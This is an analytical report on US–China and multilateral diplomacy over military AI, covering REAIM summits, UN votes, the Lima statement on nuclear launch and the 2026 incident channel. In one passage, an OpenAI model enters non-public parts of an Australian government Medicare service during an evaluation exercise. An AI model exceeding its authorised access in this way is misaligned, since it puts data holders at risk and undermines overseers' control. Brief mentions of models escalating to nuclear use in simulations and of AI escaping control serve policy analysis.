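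At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed 20 principles on military AI, according to Reuters. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The principles affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also call for states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows it. A researcher who advised on the process told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. Others hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies.

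The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would prefer responsible limits on everyone but fears being the only one to observe them. This helps explain why a state might refuse a binding limit. It is a weaker explanation for refusing a voluntary promise to test its systems, because any competent army would want to test them anyway. The change of administration better explains the US refusal, since the United States had endorsed similar promises in Seoul 17 months earlier.

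### The Global Commission

At the Hague summit the Dutch government announced a Global Commission on REAIM, a group of independent experts chaired by the former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared in September 2025. *Responsible by Design* mainly argues that a military has to plan for responsibility from the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired, because a commander in battle cannot correct poor data or an untested model. The commission also wants decisions on using nuclear weapons to stay with humans.

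This approach suits AI better than rules that apply only at the moment of attack. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour may formally be in control but have no time to check any of them, and only earlier choices about software and staffing could give that officer more time. The commission's members, much like participants in a Track 2 dialogue, advise governments but cannot commit them. After the commission's report, fewer governments endorsed the A Coruña principles than had endorsed either of the earlier documents.

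### The American declaration

The United States announced its own text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department revised it with other governments and relaunched it in November 2023. Endorsing states promise ten measures, including legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, training for operators, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

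The first draft of the American declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, worded much like the later passage in the Seoul document, but the November version left it out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most American allies but not China or Russia. China had accepted the Dutch text at The Hague, so it is unlikely to have objected to voluntary principles as such. Endorsing the American declaration would have meant joining a group that China, the Pentagon's main rival, had no part in designing.

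The declaration was never legally binding, and its practical status under the second Trump administration is doubtful. It asks other armies to follow standards that the United States said it already met, so it depends on American practice. The administration has since ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive, did not join the A Coruña document and helped remove similar language in Geneva. Other endorsing states can still keep their promises, but they now have much less reason to think that doing so aligns them with American policy.

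### Votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions are not binding and no state can veto them, so the votes show governments' positions more clearly than the Geneva talks do.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
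| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

China abstained on the first of these resolutions. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the one on military AI, bringing the subject of their summits to the United Nations and asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

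The American vote changed between 2024 and 2025. The United States already opposed binding rules under Biden, as it did in Geneva in 2021, but it supported resolutions and voluntary principles as an alternative. Under Trump, it no longer supports many of the voluntary texts either. This matters for China policy because advocates of security channels mostly propose voluntary steps, such as notification and hotlines. The administration may object to multilateral texts in particular, since it agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China in the same year that it declined to endorse the A Coruña principles.

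Mexico led the resolution on AI in nuclear command. It drew far less support than the others, and many American allies abstained. A government could oppose the resolution and still support human control of nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to using nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have usually preferred to make such promises in their own words, and a resolution would let states without nuclear weapons raise the subject again every year.

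### Who took part, and what large forums can do

Diplomats led nearly all of this work. Disarmament ambassadors ran the Geneva talks, with military and technical experts in supporting roles, and the disputes over the September 2026 edits were mostly between lawyers. Foreign ministries handled the General Assembly votes. The State Department launched the American declaration, although much of its content came from Pentagon policy. Defence ministries had their largest role at the REAIM summits, which the Dutch and South Korean foreign and defence ministers hosted jointly. Even there, officers did not draft rules for each other's forces the way American and Soviet naval officers did in 1972.

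Large forums have withstood political disputes better than the military channels between the United States and China. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but it still sent a delegation to the REAIM summit in Seoul that September. Skipping a summit of 90 countries would do little to punish the United States, because attending is not a concession to it.

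The summits and UN talks also give other countries some influence over rules that the two powers might never write themselves. The Netherlands and South Korea put military AI on the agenda, and the Geneva experts produced a definition of autonomous weapons that American, Russian and Chinese delegates all accepted. The American delegate said such a definition had "long eluded us". A shared definition would help two officers discussing a drone incident, because they would mean the same thing by "autonomous".

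Governments cannot use a conference to handle an incident while it is happening, and few would describe a failure of their own weapons to 127 others. The consensus rule in Geneva also lets a third country, such as Russia, block something that the United States and China might both accept. The most promising American suggestion of 2026 would avoid both problems. At the September preparatory meeting, the American delegate proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a "confidence building and transparency measure". The United States and China could start such an exchange between themselves without waiting for a mandate from Geneva.

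## 2023 and 2024: the Geneva talks and the statement on human control of nuclear launch

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed in matching words that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had sought that statement for more than a year.

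### Woodside

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that the nuclear powers might agree to keep "a human in the loop" for nuclear command and control, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That autumn, newspapers reported that Biden and Xi would announce something similar when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November.

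Biden and Xi announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through these talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirmed this in two sentences. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found China's official account vaguer than the American one. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, about nuclear command.

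Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offers several reasons for the failure. The two countries had barely discussed military AI before. The United States had already promised human control unilaterally in 2022, so it was offering China nothing new in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, a bias known as reactive devaluation. Other governments also had doubts. That same month the State Department dropped a similar passage from its declaration on military AI, and Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins explained that it might have become a "stumbling block" for states considering endorsement.

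### One meeting in Geneva

Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024 and made progress towards starting AI talks in the spring (Magnier, *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*). The delegations met on 14 May. The details below come from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and from the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

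| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council staff; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other agencies | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
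| Points it reported raising | Safe and trustworthy AI; misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | A leading role for the United Nations; objections to American restrictions on Chinese AI |

Chhabra belonged to the national security staff, but neither government listed a defence ministry or an intelligence agency among the participants.

Neither public account mentions AI escaping human control, but four attendees later said the Americans had raised it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match humans at any intellectual task, so they found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler,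 who was in Geneva for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in building such AI, or as unaware of its risks, as they seemed.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China on Biden's National Security Council staff, gives a harsher account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. This may be slightly unfair, since Beijing's list included the science and industry ministries, though it doesn't show whether they sent engineers. Brookings also blames mismatched delegations for the lack of progress. All the named witnesses are American, so it would be useful to know how the meeting looked to Yang Tao.

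Expectations for the Geneva talks had been low. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, noted that the participants were mid-level officials and that neither government had promised results. It recommended human control of nuclear weapons as a topic for the next round.

The Geneva talks were not followed by a second round. Sullivan and Wang agreed in Beijing that August to continue cooperating on AI (Lim, 2024, *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*), but the American election was only ten weeks away. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. The newsletter aisafetychina describes the result as a two-year freeze. The dispute over chips probably made both sides less interested in a second meeting in 2024,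 but from January 2025 the lack of interest seems to have been mainly on the American side.

### From refusal to agreement

In a separate effort shortly before the Geneva meeting, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledges that only humans would control nuclear weapons, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. In June The Washington Times (2024) listed this pledge among the American aims for talks with China, along with a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and information exchange on testing. But the White House had already disclosed that China refused to make the pledge, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. In July China suspended its separate nuclear talks with Washington, and in September it declined to endorse the Seoul summit's document,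 which contained a broader version of the pledge.

On 16 November 2024, Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear launch. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied. "We had this agreement today." The exchange is in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

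Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and he told the Los Angeles Times that they tended to see any limit on a capability as "a trap". Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would visibly depart from Moscow by agreeing with Washington. Sullivan is describing his own success, but the public refusals of 2023 and 2024 support his account.

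Some accounts, including Lora Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), credit the pledge to the Geneva talks. But if Sullivan is right about the dates, the negotiation had begun by the time of the Woodside summit, and his own conversations with Wang probably mattered more. The negotiation would then resemble Kissinger's channel with Dobrynin, in which a national security adviser and a diplomat settled a military question. Sullivan mentions no military officers on either side. But Xi endorsed the result, and he chairs the Central Military Commission, which would issue China's nuclear orders according to research Saalman cites.

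### The two texts

The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with the official English version in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical wording |
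| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |
| AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and international cooperation" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer, enhance international cooperation" |

The nuclear clause is identical in the two sides' versions, while the rest of the passage has the same content in slightly different words. This suggests that they negotiated the clause word by word. The clause does not mention AI, and only the surrounding sentences make clear what the leaders were worried about.

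The Lima statement is also a modest commitment. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present it "as an agreement", but in the published text the leaders only affirm the need for human control. They signed nothing, did not define human control and arranged no follow-up. Later descriptions have often made the statement sound stronger. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also cover warning systems, communications and planning, whereas the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

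### A human decision based on a false alarm

Suppose a country uses an AI system to interpret its early-warning sensors. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises only one false alarm a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century. Over a hundred years there will be about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. (These numbers are invented.)

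One night the system falsely reports twenty missiles heading for the country's silos. The president's summary gives its reliability as 99 per cent, which the president takes to mean that an attack is almost certainly under way. Nobody has time to check the raw data, and after eight minutes the president orders a retaliatory strike. The order is consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision.

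Real warning systems reduce this danger by comparing independent sensors, such as satellites and radar, but the comparison is worth much less if the same AI model interprets both. The president also needed more than the final say. According to European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The president in the example had the authority but not the time, and misunderstood the confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile alarm in 1983, could at least treat it as a possible malfunction.

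The Lima statement doesn't cover advice about targets either. A planning system could recommend how many weapons to fire and at what, and a leader short of time might see only the options it had generated. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The Lima statement would not stop a president from asking one of those models what to do. The article argues that the fear of AI launching weapons by itself has distracted people from more realistic dangers, and a president relying on a model's advice is probably one of them.

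The statement also leaves out non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, such as an autonomous drone destroying a mobile missile launcher or a cyber tool disabling a command network. Chinese experts have worried about such attacks for some time. Saalman summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued AI could help the United States find and track mobile launchers. Even doubts about China's ability to retaliate could push leaders towards firing first, so AI could be dangerous without destroying that ability.

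Some experts want to close this gap. AsiaOne reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously.

### Other promises on human control

The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France went further than the Lima sentence, because it covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover the false alarm in the example, though an officer who merely forwarded the computer's summary might still count as involved. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which also published Saalman's study, analysed the document and point to a separate promise of procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information"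 in a crisis.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made the same promise for the United States alone, covering decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. The Trump administration had not released its own review when Saalman wrote in February 2026, so it is unclear how binding the 2022 wording still is.

In the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This gives the principle a basis in law, independent of any presidential readout. But a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition, and this one focuses on carrying out an order, whereas the danger of a false alarm is that it could lead a president to give one.

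Russia is the least committed of the three largest nuclear powers to human control of nuclear launch. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Washington Times describes Perimeter as able to launch missiles automatically and says it reportedly remains in use. Other accounts, including David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, say duty officers in a bunker would make the final decision. If these accounts are right, Russia could accept the Lima wording without dismantling Perimeter, and its objections to such language are more about politics than about the system. According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly pledged human control over nuclear use.

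### AI in nuclear-related systems

Saalman examined how far China, India and the United States are using AI in their nuclear forces and supporting systems. The United States publishes far more official information than China, and India publishes the least, so Saalman also used technical journals, industry reports and the press. The results indicate what each country may be doing but do not prove that a particular system is in service.

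The Chinese list includes precision guidance for hypersonic glide vehicles and for the DF-26 missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It also includes radars, early-warning platforms and two types of bomber, where AI may help crews understand their surroundings and make decisions. The American list has more to do with maintenance and testing. It covers diagnostics for nuclear command systems, planning for the B-52 bomber and the use of OpenAI models at the national laboratories. American developers are also testing AI-piloted aircraft that could support nuclear-capable ones. A 2026 interview in War on the Rocks similarly describes some use of AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, with most of the Pentagon's effort going into intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

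None of these uses contradicts the Lima statement, because a person can still decide whether to launch, but most of them affect what that person knows or how well the weapons work. Saalman also notes a problem with weapons that have both nuclear and conventional roles. The United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to the use of conventional force. A missile that can carry either type of warhead could fall under both standards, and an adversary watching it prepare for launch would not know which one applied. China's definition of human control is unclear.

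China has since returned to vaguer language. A November 2025 white paper called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", the expression China had used in 2021, and did not single out nuclear weapons. This is not necessarily a retreat from the Lima statement, since nuclear weapons are presumably relevant, but China did not use the convenient opportunity to repeat the more precise wording.

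### Was the statement worth having?

Sullivan's own remarks give sceptics some support. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and later admitted that the statement might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit". McGuire thinks the statement was sensible but no model for anything harder, because nuclear launch is probably "a class of one". He knows of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

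Nobody can verify the promise either. Neither country would admit an inspector to a command post. Even if one were admitted, the inspector could see officers at their desks without learning how much they relied on software, and the software could change the next day.

Verification matters less than usual here, though, because leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the launch decision for themselves. They have much weaker reasons to keep AI out of early warning and planning, where it saves time. A promise to keep humans in control of launch is therefore easier to believe than a promise to limit AI in those areas would be, but it also restrains the two governments less.

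The statement's defenders mostly claim that it set a precedent. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", and the European Leadership Network considers it encouraging despite its lack of detail. Lonergan sees an echo of it in a phrase from the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, but this is weaker support because the phrase does not mention nuclear weapons. Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments find it easy to disavow nuclear launches by AI but have yet to make formal commitments against them.

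The long negotiation is better evidence of the statement's value. If China had given up nothing by agreeing to it, Beijing would have had little reason to refuse it in public and then accept it from Biden, though it may have been saving the concession for a summit. Either way, China accepted in a bilateral text a principle that it had declined to endorse in a broader form at the much larger Seoul summit, which is a modest argument for direct channels between the two governments.

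The obvious next step is to agree on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally support the principle but have not agreed on how to define it or put it into practice. Jiang wants a shared US–China definition so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Saalman suggests starting with the specific functions AI performs, because outsiders can use the available reports to compare these more easily than official doctrine. For example, officials might explain how an officer checks a radar warning before it reaches a leader, without revealing how that leader would order a launch.

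## 2025 and 2026: the US–China AI dialogue led by finance officials

The AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue in 2025. Washington and Beijing spent much of that year on a trade war and then a truce, so the officials in regular contact were those negotiating tariffs. In 2026 those officials took over the AI dialogue as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States, and his usual counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy.

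### From Beijing to New York

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A week earlier, according to Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Bessent. American media named three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. The Wire China cautions that the list had no official confirmation. If the list was accurate, the planned agenda went beyond misuse by non-state actors to include loss of control and military AI.

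On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026).

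That would have meant July at the latest, but in late July the two governments had still not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One of Reuters' sources said China would need another month of internal consultations to choose which ministries to send. China wanted technical rather than political talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed that the meeting was now expected in September, before President Xi's visit to Washington.

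Bessent and He met in New York on the weekend before that visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused in these talks on creating a channel for serious AI incidents. Less than two weeks earlier, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026), he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

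### Which meeting was the first round

After the Washington summit, both governments referred to the "next" exchange on AI, which implies that one had already taken place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the "next round". Neither government said which earlier meeting it meant.

The US–China AI dialogue probably did not meet over the summer. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official AI dialogue had been in May 2024. Officials may have mentioned AI at trade meetings in June or July, but Xiao, who works on these questions at Tsinghua University, evidently did not count that as a dialogue.

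"Next" could also refer back to the 2024 Geneva meeting, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls the first AI dialogue between the two governments. But the Trump administration presents its own dialogue as new and is unlikely to have continued the Biden administration's numbering.

Both governments were probably counting the meeting between Bessent and He in New York as the first round under Trump, although no official text confirms this. If so, the dialogue began modestly. AI presumably shared the agenda with tariffs, and there is little public sign of the technical delegations that China had wanted.

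### The two September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results of the visit late on the 25th in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

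| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The passages are so similar that the two sides almost certainly negotiated them together. The American wording would also have allowed a meeting in October, but under both versions the period for meeting ended on 30 November.

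The White House said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz. The Chinese text never uses the term, so Beijing seems at most to have accepted that Washington would use it. In an emergency, a duty officer who did not know Trump's usage might think that a message about an "SI incident" concerned AI far beyond human ability rather than a malfunctioning commercial model. The planners of the 1963 hotline worried enough about translation errors to send messages in two languages.

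China Military's list of the summit's eight results puts AI seventh, after trade and narcotics and before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order may mean nothing, but each government gave the dialogue and the channel about three sentences, which gives some idea of where AI stood among the results.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He probably accepted the incident channel because it does not slow down any American company.

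### Bessent's agenda of 10 November

Bessent explained what he wanted from the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. The speech was mostly about trade, and Bessent introduced the AI dialogue after two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

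He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The direct channel would let each government promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

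Bessent described the first two items as expectations and the channel as already agreed. China's public summary lists neither testing nor human judgement, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Both may therefore be American proposals that China had not yet accepted.

The emphasis had also changed since May, when Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors, which requires each government to restrain others. Testing and incident reports are harder to discuss because they concern failures of the two countries' own models, so each side would have to admit weaknesses. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could obstruct even this.

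### What nobody has published about the incident channel

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 memorandum on the real hotline at least settled who had to deliver the messages. For the AI channel, neither government has said:

- which office in each capital would send and receive messages;
- what makes an incident serious enough to report;
- what an alert would contain;
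- what the receiving government should do next.

OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the intrusion did not become a security crisis.

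If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, China's network defenders would have seen an intrusion coming from an American company's computers and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. An early explanation would have been very useful, but OpenAI would first have had to notice what its model was doing and tell an American agency. That agency would have had to judge the incident serious and find the office that runs the channel. In Beijing, whoever received the message would have had to pass it to the network's defenders. No published rule requires any of these steps or sets a time limit for them.

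The Chinese side would then have had to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had broken into a network on purpose could use the same channel to blame a runaway model. An honest message would probably have to include technical evidence, such as the time of the intrusion and the addresses it came from, that the defenders could compare with their own records. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

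Bessent referred to incidents involving each country's "models", which suggests he had systems like OpenAI's in mind. But neither September text defines an AI incident, and either could cover an autonomous military aircraft that strays across a border.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

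- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

These are different rules. The first is very broad. It would require a human for each shot from an AI-guided ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, and the human would probably be too slow. The third would allow that gun, but it would also allow an AI system to choose every target in a campaign once an officer had approved the start of the operation. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since forwarding a machine's recommendation could count.

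The narrower versions are easier to reconcile with American policy. In Geneva that September, American diplomats had reportedly pushed to remove a requirement that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. It would be odd if the same government promised ten weeks later to involve humans in every military decision.

The Chinese account does not confirm any of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's recommendation that the two countries guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. The White House does not seem to have published its own account of the bilateral meeting. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding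 would work.

This makes it much weaker evidence than the Lima statement of November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons but appeared in the same words in both governments' accounts. Bessent was close to the talks and had little reason to invent an agreement, but he may have described a friendly exchange between the presidents as something firmer than Xi intended. He also has no authority over the armed forces. A matching Chinese statement would be better confirmation, as would a sentence to this effect in the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons.

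Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### The declaration with Russia

President Putin was also in Shenzhen, and on the same day he, Trump and Xi agreed in a declaration to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House released the declaration, according to *Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks* (Ulebor, 2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* (2026) describes a pledge to avoid nuclear war and reports remaining differences over Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) doubted that the meeting would change these disputes or the one over AI.

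The declaration could matter more for military AI than Bessent's dialogue. Talks on nuclear risk would be a natural place to discuss software in early-warning systems, which neither the Lima statement nor the September texts address. The talks would also include Russia, the least committed of the three countries to human control of nuclear launch, and could make little progress without people who know how the three arsenals work. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024, so even a promise to talk is a change. Nobody has yet said who would lead the talks.

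### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. A week later the governments had not announced a date for a separate exchange. The Chinese account of the Xi–Trump meeting includes a call for more communication on AI but does not report a round of the dialogue, and Reuters' report of Bessent's television interview does not mention one. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the exchange had taken place.

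Both governments could claim that the exchange took place, since Bessent was in Shenzhen and the presidents discussed AI. The New York meeting, if that was the first round, was also part of a larger set of talks. If the Shenzhen discussions count, the dialogue has so far been an agenda item at other meetings. Alternatively, the exchange may have been postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give their officials another opportunity to hold it.

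A dedicated session with experts from both sides, like the one Reuters' sources were expecting in July, has probably not happened. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is open.

### Why finance officials lead

The simplest explanation is that Bessent and He were already talking. Their economic teams had negotiated the trade truce, and both governments had reason to think that a subject given to them would reach the presidents. Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel less than a week after Bessent worked on it in New York, whereas Sullivan had needed more than a year to get one sentence on nuclear weapons.

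Finance ministries also have some relevant experience, because they are used to dangers that begin inside private companies and then cross borders, such as a bank failure. Since companies build frontier AI, this experience may suit part of the problem better than that of defence ministries, which are more used to dangers that begin with another state's forces.

But a treasury cannot test an AI model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about evaluating models often lack political or regulatory authority, and the officials with authority lack specialists who can evaluate frontier models. The paper lists nine US bodies or groups of agencies that could contribute, including the Treasury, the government's AI testing centre, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department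 and the State Department. Bessent could get the presidents to endorse an exchange of testing practices, but people from other agencies would have to conduct it.

China's preference for technical talks could reverse the mismatch that Americans complained of in Geneva in 2024. If China now sends engineers to meet Treasury officials, the two delegations will again have different expertise.

Putting AI among economic subjects also exposes it to economic disputes. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future now depends on Miami. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told the Singapore broadcaster CNA that the new restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could test the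 countries' fragile détente. If the truce fails, the officials responsible for AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs. They may also be tempted to bargain across the two subjects, for example by offering a promise about AI testing in exchange for a purchase of soybeans.

### What is lost without the armed forces

The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, and the public texts do not connect it to the AI channel. An incident involving a military AI system could therefore fall under either channel or neither.

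In 1995 Norway's notice of its rocket launch reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the officers watching the radar. An AI alert to He Lifeng's staff would be just as useless if it did not reach the people watching Chinese networks or airspace in time. Those people mostly work for the armed forces and the security agencies, so a channel opened by finance officials would still need a fast way to reach them.

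The dialogue also lacks people who could turn the Shenzhen understanding into usable rules. Those rules would have to specify which actions count as "major" and what an officer must know before approving one. In 1972 naval officers could write rules about signals, distances and gun turrets because they knew what frightened a ship's crew. Bessent and He have no such knowledge, and no public account of the dialogue mentions officers who could supply it.

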